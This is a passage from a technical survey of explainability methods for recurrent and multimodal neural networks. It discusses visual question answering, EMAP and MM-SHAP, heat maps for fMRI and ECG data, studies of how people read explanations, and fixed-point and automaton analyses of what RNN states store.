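These counts favour LRP, but they measure how plausible the explanations seem to people. People expect "shape" to matter in a question about shape, while the network might recognize the type of question from another word. Masking also selected "shape" most often, which provides some support because masking measures the network's own response. Deleting the words each method selected and measuring the change in the answer would have compared the methods more directly.

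In individual examples, Gradient × Input tended to favour the last words of a question, while LRP could give a high score to the word "color" near the beginning. Samek and colleagues suggest that the forget gate made the gradient vanish, but that can't be the whole explanation, because forget gates shrink LRP scores just as much. Saturated units are a more likely cause, because they weaken only the gradient. Samek and colleagues could not tell from the question heat maps alone which method was better.

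The image maps were more useful, especially for wrong answers. Samek and colleagues examined three confident errors on questions about colour. Each time, the object with the most relevance had the colour the network answered. In one scene, a grey cube hid most of a small purple object, and the network answered "gray". In another, the question was about a grey sphere in front of a cylinder, but the network picked out a yellow sphere.

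Arras and colleagues show a different kind of error, in which a network gave brown as the colour of a small red ball. LRP assigned 88 per cent of the relevance to that ball, so the network had apparently found the right object but got its colour wrong. A developer can use the heat map to tell these errors apart, and would need to fix them differently.

But the heat maps didn't show why the network chose the yellow sphere. Samek and colleagues compared the highlighted object with the question and the scene, and concluded that the network had misunderstood "in front of". The reader had to work out the interaction between the words and the positions.

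### Networks that answer from the question alone

The LSTM in the *VQA* study answered about half of the questions correctly without any picture. Jabri and colleagues later did well on an early version of the task with a method that ignored the image, as Hessel and Lee (2020) recount in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*. A network can often guess the answer from the kind of question. For example, "two" was the most common answer to questions that began with "How many", as Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP*.

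Researchers responded with balanced data sets such as VQA 2.0 and GQA, which make it harder to answer questions from one input alone. Balancing reduced the problem but didn't remove it. LSTMs that read only the question still reached 44.3 per cent accuracy on VQA 2.0 and 41.1 per cent on GQA. Balancing also isn't suitable for all data. For example, if researchers are studying what makes posts on a social network popular, rebalancing the posts could hide the pattern they want to find.

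### Removing the interactions with EMAP

Comparing a network with a simpler one is also unreliable, because a better score may come from better processing of each input and not from combining them. Hessel and Lee therefore compare a trained network with a version of itself that has no interactions. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), runs the network on every text in a test set paired with every image, including pairs that don't belong together. It then replaces each original output f(t_i, v_i) with

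$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j) + \frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i) - \frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the text's average output over all images, the second is the image's average output over all texts, and the third is the overall average. The result is the sum of one score for the text and one for the image. Hessel and Lee prove that no other such sum has a lower squared error relative to the network's outputs over all pairs. The method needs 250,000 outputs for 500 examples.

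To check the method, they trained a small network on artificial data in which the label depended on multiplying two vectors. EMAP reduced its accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing. They then applied EMAP to LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images. Its accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 41.0 per cent on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 and 18.1 per cent. LXMERT therefore used interactions between image and text, but much of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

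The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures or predicting which Reddit posts would be popular. On six of them, EMAP made almost no difference. In one sentiment task, the best interactive model had an accuracy of 80.9 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for a linear model. The interactive model still reached 80.7 per cent after EMAP removed its interactions, so most of its advantage must have come from how it processed the text and the image separately.

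However, unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a network has no interactions. For the earlier network that needs both features, if the four combinations are equally common, EMAP gives ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾ when both are present, ¼ when one is present and −¼ when neither is. With a threshold of one half, every classification is still correct, although the interaction term is 1. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present, EMAP would give ½ in all four cases, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Hessel and Lee found that sums of this kind can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two such features.

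EMAP therefore tests whether a network's accuracy on a data set depends on interactions. In question answering, many of its artificial pairs are also unnatural. For example, a question about the colour of a hydrant may be paired with a photograph that doesn't contain one. The network's outputs for these pairs affect the averages, even though they may be of little interest in themselves.

### Perceptual score and MM-SHAP

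Other tests measure how much a network relies on each input. The perceptual score, which Gat and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how far accuracy falls when the image or the text is replaced with one from another example. Parcalabescu and Frank object that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a network may rely on the image and still give a wrong answer, in which case replacing the image can't lower accuracy.

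Their alternative, MM-SHAP, uses the network's output whether or not it is correct. It divides the image into patches, usually 16, and estimates a Shapley value φ for every patch and every piece of text. The share of the text is then

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{j\in \text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

The absolute values prevent a patch that supports an answer from cancelling one that counts against it.

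Parcalabescu and Frank tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, all of them transformers. On a benchmark in which the models had to tell correct captions from slightly altered ones, the text's share was 50.7 per cent for CLIP, 41.9 per cent for LXMERT and between 56 and 62 per cent for the versions of ALBEF. Earlier researchers had disagreed over whether such models rely mainly on text or on images, and these results suggest that it depends on the model and the task. When LXMERT judged ordinary captions, the text's share was 35.5 per cent for matching captions and 62.8 per cent for mismatched ones.

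The measure is also fairly independent of accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2 per cent on captions with small numbers to 42.6 per cent on a harder version designed to detect models biased towards small numbers, but the text's share barely changed, from 47.3 to 46.4 per cent.

A share of 50 per cent is hard to interpret because all three networks in the first table would get it, whether they needed both inputs, added them or needed only one. CLIP computes its score by multiplying an image vector by a text vector, and a product tends to give both factors the same Shapley value. CLIP's balance may therefore partly reflect how it combines the inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank also estimate the Shapley values from a small sample of combinations, and argue that the errors average out over a data set. But they take absolute values before averaging, which prevents positive and negative errors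 from cancelling, so some error may remain.

The table shows how differently the tests describe LXMERT on question answering, where its normal accuracy is 72.5 per cent.

| Test | Image | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only this input | 8% | 31% |
| Perceptual score | 32.5 | 41.6 |
| Share of contributions in MM-SHAP | 48.5% | 51.5% |

The perceptual score suggests that LXMERT relies more on the question, while its MM-SHAP score is balanced. Applying the interaction formula to the accuracies in the first row gives 72.5 − 8 − 31 = 33.5 percentage points, plus whatever accuracy the network has with neither input. This is close to the 30 points that LXMERT lost under EMAP on VQA 2.0. Nearly half of its accuracy seems to depend on having the image and the question together, which neither of the other rows shows.

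LXMERT's accuracy of 31 per cent without the image is also well below the 44.3 per cent of LSTMs trained on questions alone. LXMERT could presumably have learned to guess from the question just as well, but an input without an image is unlike those it usually processes.

### Explaining transformers and combined networks with the same tools

Most current multimodal models are transformers. Many of them turn image patches into vectors and put these in the same sequence as the words, so image and text can interact in every attention layer. The relation network instead encodes the whole question as a single vector of 128 numbers before combining it with the image.

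EMAP and MM-SHAP are the easiest methods to apply to combined networks, because they need only inputs and outputs and don't have to pass anything back through an LSTM. MM-SHAP removes words by replacing them with a special mask symbol. LXMERT and ALBEF were trained with that symbol to fill in missing words. An ordinary LSTM has no such symbol, which leaves the usual problem of what to put in place of a removed word. Computing time is another problem for networks with a convolutional part. MM-SHAP took about 15 seconds per image and caption for LXMERT, compared with 2 for ALBEF, because LXMERT has to run a CNN again for every masked version.

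Researchers have taken LRP in the opposite direction, from recurrent networks to transformers. The comparison of LRP rules described earlier tested transformers only on text, so it doesn't show which rule would divide relevance more accurately between words and image patches.

Activation patching, a common tool in current work on transformers, would also work on a relation network. Replacing part of the LSTM's final state with the corresponding part from another question could be informative, whereas replacing the whole state is equivalent to asking the other question. A linear probe might find the directions in the state that indicate whether the question is about colour or material. If changing only those directions made the network name the same object's material instead of its colour, the network would have to store the property being asked about separately from the object the question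 refers to.

Research on these two kinds of network also supports the idea that shared pretrained networks help explanation methods advance. Arras and colleagues had to program and train the relation network themselves because its inventors hadn't released their code. LXMERT was publicly available, and at least four groups measured how it used images and text. Their disagreements were easier to investigate because they had all studied the same model.

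## Medical applications and studies of human readers

In medicine and brain research, the reader of an explanation often knows more about the data than the people who built the network. A neuroscientist knows which brain regions respond to faces, and a cardiologist knows which part of a heartbeat changes in a given disease. Researchers have relied on this knowledge to judge explanations of combined networks, although an expert's agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the network works.

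### DeepLight

*Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepLight, a combined network for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Volunteers looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools, and the network had to identify the kind of picture from a single scan. After preprocessing, each scan was a block of 74 by 92 by 81 small cubes called voxels.

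DeepLight divides each scan into 81 horizontal slices, and eight convolutional layers reduce each slice to 960 numbers. One LSTM processes the slices from the bottom of the brain to the top, a second processes them from top to bottom, and the network classifies the scan from their final outputs. The recurrence therefore runs through space instead of time, and the network carries over no information from earlier scans.

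Thomas and colleagues explained each decision with LRP, which passed the score back through the LSTMs to the slices and then through the convolutional layers to the voxels. They used the signal-take-all rule for gates and the ε rule elsewhere. The ε rule may have been a poor choice for the convolutional layers, since it did badly on the image side of the relation network in the CLEVR-XAI tests a year later.

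They trained the network on 70 people and tested it on 30 others. It classified 68.3 per cent of the test scans correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for a standard method that uses one small cluster of voxels and 48.0 per cent for a linear model of the whole brain. They explained only the correctly classified scans, so the maps can't help anyone understand the errors.

To check the maps, they used NeuroSynth, a database that links terms in published articles to the brain locations those articles report. They marked the top tenth of the voxels in each person's map and measured the overlap with NeuroSynth's map for the same kind of picture. DeepLight's maps matched better than those of three standard methods for bodies, faces and places, but two of the standard methods matched better for tools.

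This check tests the recurrent part to some extent, because the order of the slices corresponds to height in the brain. If LRP had passed relevance to the wrong slices, the maps would have marked regions at the wrong height. But the network reads the slices in both directions, which makes the task easier because every slice is within 40 steps of the end of one of the two LSTMs.

The check was also rather easy to pass. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the group maps linked every expected region to the right kind of picture, but they also reported that no method linked the left postcentral gyrus to tools. The maps for faces also marked some unexpected regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex. Thomas and colleagues cited research connecting this region with emotions in faces and argued that its role doesn't contradict the result. Researchers have linked most brain regions to several functions,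 so one can usually find a similar justification for an unexpected region.

### Known brain activity as a standard

In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) examined whether explanations that agree with known brain activity are also faithful to the network. They used fMRI data from three experiments, with 44, 44 and 58 people. They compared each method's maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same data, and separately tested whether the maps identified the voxels the network needed for its decisions.

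Gradient-based maps were closer to the standard analysis, while LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at finding the voxels the network needed. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack therefore recommend gradient-based maps for learning about the brain and the other three methods for understanding the network.

Redundancy could produce this result. If two brain regions respond to faces in the same way, the statistical analysis marks both, but a network can classify every scan correctly using only one of them. A faithful map would then mark one region and miss half of the known activity. DeepLight's good match with NeuroSynth and its poorer match for tools are therefore equally weak evidence about whether its maps are faithful. Removing the marked voxels and classifying the scans again would have been more informative, as in the brain-scan test of input-cell attention.

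The 2022 comparison used CNNs with three-dimensional filters, which process the whole brain at once and need no LSTM. The DeepLight researchers had already compared a "2D" and a "3D" version of DeepLight in *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding* (2021), and they kept LRP as the explanation method for both.

### Recent studies of heart and brain signals

Medical researchers still build combined networks. *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification* (2026) describes a network with a GRU that classifies heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The paper illustrates its Grad-CAM explanations with heat maps over representative test signals. As with captioning networks, the maps don't show what the recurrent part retained. The network receives only one short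 window around each heartbeat, so the GRU can't carry information from one window to the next.

*Explainable CNN–BiLSTM Framework for Multi-Class Sleep Apnea Severity Detection* (2026) describes a network that sorts patients into four levels of sleep apnea from a single ECG lead. It combines a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM, and attention. The explanations use SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values. The SHAP scores depend on the whole network's output, so they include the effect of the LSTM but don't separate it from the effects of the CNN and the attention layer.

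*Explainable Temporal Deep Learning for EEG‐Based Depression Detection Using Resting‐State Brain Dynamics* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer to show which moments in the brain signals mattered, and uses SHAP to show which electrodes mattered. This avoids relying on one map for both, an approach that often failed in Ismail and colleagues' tests on artificial signals. But the separate results can't show whether a particular electrode mattered at a particular moment. The paper describes its results as descriptive and makes no claim about causes in the brain.

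Other studies draw stronger conclusions from similar pictures. In *Generalizable Hybrid Wavelet–Deep Learning Architecture for Robust Arrhythmia Detection* (2025), Grad-CAM highlighted the tall spike of each heartbeat (the QRS complex), the T-wave after it and sometimes the P-wave before it. The paper concludes that the model relies on the heart's activity and not on noise. However, these features make up almost all of a normal heartbeat except the flat stretches, so even a poor map would probably highlight at least one of them.

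Case studies like these can show that a method runs on a given network and that experts find its results sensible, but to show that the results are faithful, researchers must also intervene on the network or its input.

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) tested its explanations by deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the input. This lowered the network's confidence by 42.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for random scores. Randomizing the network's weights also changed the explanations substantially. These tests are much better evidence than a few pictures, but random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. The QRS complex, the largest spike in a heartbeat, received 61 per cent of the importance, and removing it would probably disturb most classifiers. Deleting the tallest parts of the trace without consulting the explanation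 would have been a harder comparison.

Such checks have been uncommon in cardiology. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a systematic review by Salih and colleagues, which found that 43 per cent of studies didn't assess the quality of their explanations. 37 per cent compared them with earlier literature, 11 per cent consulted clinicians, and 11 per cent used quantitative measures or statistics.

The available explanation methods also influence which networks researchers build. *MM-GradCAM* (2026) states that one reason to prefer CNNs for ECGs is that explanation methods can be applied to the last convolutional layer. If other researchers choose the same way, fewer of them will build recurrent networks and need methods to explain them, which helps the shortage of such methods persist.

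### How stable heat maps of ECGs are

Attribution methods are not necessarily reliable on heart signals, even when the network is purely convolutional. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on CNNs trained with more than 870,000 ECGs. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

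For most methods, the average correlation between maps from networks trained for the same diagnosis was between 0.41 and 0.65. It was lowest for guided Grad-CAM, at 0.29, and highest for SmoothGrad, at 0.82. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, as the hand-built LSTMs that Hao compared did, so low agreement doesn't always indicate a flaw in the method.

High agreement can also be misleading. When Arends and colleagues replaced all the weights of one network with random values, the maps from SmoothGrad, plain gradients and guided backpropagation still correlated somewhat with the originals. Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG or the network's design rather than from what the network learned.

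*Evaluating gradient based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, an earlier study, compared nine methods by having medical experts judge the heat maps and by testing the maps with altered inputs. No method was consistently the best. So a doctor who sees a single heat map over an ECG has little way of knowing whether another method or a retrained network would have highlighted the same waves.

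### What people without medical training prefer

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), compared explanations of predictions from four CNNs, which classified photographs, the sentiment of tweets, spoken words and heartbeats. They recruited 455 people online, who made 4,970 choices between two explanations of the same prediction.

One of the methods, explanation by example, shows the training examples whose activations in the last convolutional layer are most similar to those of the input. It doesn't highlight anything. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. A dash means the researchers didn't use the method on that kind of data.

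| Method | Photographs | Text | Sound | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by example | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

In the table, people strongly preferred examples to heat maps even on photographs, where heat maps should be easiest to read. The figures don't show that heat maps are easier to read on photographs than on ECGs. Every comparison has one winner, so each column averages 50 per cent however clear the explanations are.

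Judging explanations by what people prefer can also penalise faithful ones. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that a heat map may highlight the sky around an aeroplane, or a flat stretch of an ECG, because the network uses it, while people expect to see the aeroplane or the heartbeat highlighted. Participants were especially ill-equipped to judge the ECG explanations, because most people can't read the traces. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers asked them whether each prediction was correct, but for ECGs they had to provide the right answer as well.

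Explanation by example might suit combined networks, because finding similar activations doesn't require a grid. One could find the training sequences whose final hidden states are closest to that of the new sequence. This would show which cases the network treats alike, but not which feature makes them similar. In a hospital, it would also show doctors other patients' records, a privacy risk that Jeyakumar and colleagues warn about.

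### Doctors and heat maps

Doctors know the signals much better, but they don't necessarily find the heat maps easier to understand. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two practising physicians Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG. Doctors can't do this themselves, so the researchers hoped the maps would show which features the network had found. The network was right for 74 per cent of the test recordings.

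The physicians closely examined 15 of the maps, chosen from normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty. Neither could find a feature of the trace that the maps highlighted consistently. Because they normally interpret each heartbeat separately, they expected the maps to highlight the same part of every heartbeat. But the maps usually highlighted different parts in different heartbeats, and the physicians' confidence in the network fell.

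The maps for women were mostly dark. The physicians suggested that the network had learned patterns typical of men and classified an ECG as female if it didn't find them. Grad-CAM can't show the influence of missing patterns well because it discards negative values.

Storås and colleagues attribute the physicians' negative impression mainly to the heat maps, not the network. But the network was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the physicians may have been right to lose confidence in it. With only two readers, neither described as a cardiologist, the study can't show which explanation is correct.

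This evidence only partly supports the claim that the gap exists because images are easier to read. The physicians knew the signal but still struggled with the maps, which came from a network without a recurrent part. Storås and colleagues also cite studies in which heat maps of X-rays and skin images failed to give doctors consistent or clinically meaningful information. DeepLight, by contrast, has two LSTMs and produces maps that neuroscientists can compare directly with a brain atlas. A map's readability seems to depend mostly on the input and on how well the reader can predict what should be highlighted. This may have slowed work on medical signals.

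### Trust and better decisions

Another group of doctors responded much more favourably. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper describes the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

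The difference from the two physicians could be due to the task, the presentation or the choice of examples. In any case, a trust rating doesn't show whether a doctor would notice a wrong prediction. A fluent report might make correct and incorrect predictions equally convincing.

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) argue in *From signal to bedside*, a letter responding to Arends and colleagues, that the effect of explanations on clinical decisions remains largely unexplored. They cite a usability study of heat maps for detecting heart attacks, in which the average usefulness rating was about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3. They propose randomized studies in which some clinicians see only the network's prediction and others also see an explanation. The studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, how well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they override the network's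 errors.

Measuring only the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses wouldn't be enough. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 80 per cent of its right predictions and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. If they make the correct diagnosis whenever they reject a wrong prediction, and an incorrect one whenever they reject a right prediction, they will be right about 68 patients. If a convincing but uninformative explanation raises both acceptance rates to 95 per cent, they will be right about 77 patients, but will catch only one of the network's 20 errors instead of four. The explanation would appear to help, although it only made the doctors less critical of a network that is usually right.

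## Case studies of what the recurrent state stores

A heat map scores the parts of an input but doesn't show what a network keeps in its hidden state from one step to the next. Researchers have studied what the hidden state stores mostly in small recurrent networks, and several of their methods have no close counterpart for CNNs.

Shahroudnejad describes two ways to visualise the inside of a CNN. One starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels until a chosen filter responds as strongly as possible. The other reconstructs an image from a layer's activations, and its results indicate that deep layers preserve the general layout but lose exact colours and textures. Unlike an ordinary CNN, which applies each layer once, a recurrent network applies the same update at every step. Researchers can therefore also treat it as a dynamical system, whose state moves and settles, or as a machine that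 switches between a limited number of states.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They then coloured each character by the value of one memory cell. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell steadily until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one became stronger as the code was indented further.

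The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training sent errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned to track short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. They also found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. But 0.9 is a low threshold for that description, because a cell whose gate stays at 0.9 keeps only 0.003 per cent of its content after 100 characters, while one whose gate stays at 0.999 keeps 90 per cent.

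The paper gives a handful of examples from networks with hundreds of cells and doesn't report how many cells could be interpreted this way. It also reports no interventions on a cell, such as holding the quotation cell at its "outside" value in the middle of a quotation to check whether a closing quotation mark becomes less likely.

The closest evidence is that the LSTM predicted line breaks much better than a model that used only the last 20 characters. Lines in the novel are about 70 characters long, so the LSTM must have somehow kept track of the distance from the last line break. This doesn't establish that the cell in the picture did the counting, since other cells could have held the same information.

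### Finding the states where a network settles

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that uses the whole state instead of single cells. It looks for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. They wrote it for networks that change continuously. For a network that updates in steps, let F be the update and x̄ the fixed input, often zero. The size of the change at state h is then

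$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\lVert F(h,\bar x) - h\rVert^2$$

The researcher records states from ordinary runs, then starts from each one and adjusts h by gradient descent to minimize q. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q is small but nonzero, h is a slow point, which can still act as a memory if the state hardly drifts during the task. Minimizing q finds both stable and unstable fixed points, whereas running the network forwards until it stops would find only stable ones.

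The next step is to replace the network near each fixed point h* with a linear approximation. A small disturbance δ becomes Jδ after one step, where J is the Jacobian at h*. Each eigenvalue λ of J is the factor by which a disturbance in one particular direction grows or shrinks per step. If the size of λ is below 1, the disturbance fades with a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lvert \ln |\lambda| \rvert}$$

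steps, the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

The latch from the earlier section has two stable fixed points, each with an eigenvalue of 0.17, and an unstable one between them. The time constant at the stable points is only about half a step, yet the latch holds its bit indefinitely. The eigenvalues at a fixed point measure how long the network retains small differences around it, and the number of stable fixed points indicates how many separate alternatives the network can store.

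Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. A pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the corresponding bit, and the network had to keep outputting all three. They searched from 600 recorded states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

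To test what the saddles did, Sussillo and Barak took one transition between memories and gradually increased the input pulse from 0 to 1. The state came closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory, so the saddle marks the threshold between keeping the old bit and accepting the new one. This is better evidence than a readable cell because they changed the input and observed the predicted effect, although they illustrate it with only that transition.

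### A running verdict along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to a practical task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained an LSTM, a GRU, a simpler gated network and a plain recurrent network on three collections of reviews. The activity of individual units seemed impossible to interpret, but in the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state.

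The roughly 500 approximate fixed points found for each design lay close together along a curve that ran in the same direction as the output weights. Such a curve is called a line attractor. The state quickly returns to the curve if pushed off it, but hardly moves along it without input. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards the positive end, words such as "horrible" towards the negative end, and neutral words had little effect. The state's position along the curve represented the network's running judgement of how positive or negative the text was.

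The linear approximation describes this in more detail. If a word x_t comes k steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is roughly

$$\Delta h_T \approx \sum_a \lambda_a^{\,k}\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{in}} x_t\big)$$

Here J^in x_t is the word's immediate effect on the state. The left eigenvector ℓ_a of J determines how much of that effect is along the corresponding right eigenvector r_a, and λ_a^k determines how much of it remains after k steps. For the slowest direction, r_a pointed along the line, and the effects of positive and negative words had projections onto ℓ_a with opposite signs.

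The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so roughly 84 per cent of the first word's effect would remain at the end in the slowest direction, and 17 per cent in the next two. The gradient fades just as slowly along the line, so vanishing saliency isn't inevitable in a trained recurrent network. Unlike the latch, a line attractor can't correct an error along the line, because every nearby position is almost as stable as the correct one.

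Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracies are consistent with this. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order was nearly as accurate as the recurrent networks, at 93.4 per cent compared with 95.1 per cent for the LSTM and 95.8 per cent for the GRU. On film reviews from IMDB, it was slightly more accurate than all four recurrent networks. Learning anything more complicated would therefore have done little to improve accuracy on this task.

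The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. Over a whole review these errors accumulated, and classification became much worse. The line describes the main mechanism well, but it can't replace the LSTM.

It also can't explain phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined such effects in a GRU trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. This GRU had a line attractor too, but changes to its state along some other directions faded much faster. The paper links these directions to the temporary effects of the two words. An early word can therefore influence the predicted sentiment in two ways, by moving the state along the line or by briefly changing how the network responds to the words that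 follow.

### Extracting a finite automaton

Some tasks require a network to follow exact rules, which a finite automaton can describe more precisely than a map of fixed points can. Early methods for extracting automata divided each hidden unit's range into intervals and treated each combination of intervals across the units as one state. With 50 units and two intervals per unit, this gives 2⁵⁰ states, about a million billion.

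*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample.

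Nobody can test every string, so Weiss and colleagues answer the second query approximately. They build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. The program explores both automata side by side until they conflict, then runs the network on a string they classify differently. If the proposed automaton is wrong, this string is the counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two and restarts the comparison, so it adds regions only when a string shows they are needed.

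Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs on 54 randomly generated automata. In 36 cases, their method recovered an automaton equivalent to the original within 30 seconds. For GRUs trained on the largest automata, with ten states and a three-letter alphabet, nearly all the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings. An older extraction method, given 1,000 seconds on the same networks, didn't finish, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

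The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the LSTM also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method couldn't capture what this LSTM had learned. The last automaton it produced had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings.

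An extracted automaton describes which strings a network accepts, but not how the network computes the answer. L* looks for the smallest automaton that fits, so if it succeeded on both of Hao's hand-built networks for finding letter pairs, it would return the same automaton for each. Integrated gradients worked on only one of these networks, so someone choosing an explanation method would also need to know how the two networks' computations differ.

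### From a small network to a Python program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted small recurrent networks into Python code. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. When the update is linear, rotating or stretching the hidden state doesn't change any output if the weights are adjusted to match. MIPS therefore uses the version with the simplest numbers and rounds weights that are very close to integers.

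Next, MIPS looks for discrete values in the hidden states. Suppose a unit only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences are all multiples of 1.5, so the unit stores the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. In other networks, the states form clusters that represent bits. MIPS lists how these integers or bits change at each step and searches for the shortest formulas that produce the same changes.

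Michaud and colleagues recorded about 10,000 states of a network that adds binary numbers and found that they fell into four clusters. The clusters represented two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The program derived from them was the carrying method taught in schools. The researchers formally verified that it is correct for binary numbers of any length, a proof that few explanations of neural networks have.

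MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this success rate covers only networks that worked. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. It also failed on the task of finding the most frequent number in a list, because the networks stored continuous values instead of integers. The networks were tiny, with 16 tasks needing only one hidden unit and the largest network having 81. MIPS also trains its own network for each task, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on LSTMs that other people have trained for other purposes.

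### Small tasks and non-linear codes

The states in these studies only had to store something small, such as three bits, a running verdict or a carry. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in text classification, the stable states form a line for two categories, a triangle for three, and a shape of N − 1 dimensions for N. If the same holds for video, a network that distinguishes the 101 actions in UCF101 could need 100 dimensions, too many to draw. One could still compute the fixed points and eigenvalues, but they would be harder to interpret.

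Most of these tools are also limited because they look for information along straight directions in the state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found GRUs that store it differently. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, so the state after reading had to contain the whole sequence.

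The smallest networks stored each position at a different scale, much as the number 372 holds three digits in one quantity. A linear probe could only multiply such a number by a constant and add another constant, which will not extract the middle digit in every case. To get the 7 from 372, one has to subtract the 300 first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones.

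They tested it by changing the stored symbols. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, they altered the state h to

$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A)$$

where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the symbols and s_j is the scale for that position. They then let the network continue and checked whether it repeated the altered sequence. For comparison, they tried to replace linear parts of the state that might store single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the percentage of sequences that the networks repeated correctly, first without any change and then after each kind of change.

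| Hidden units | No change | Single symbols, linear | Pairs, linear | Onion |
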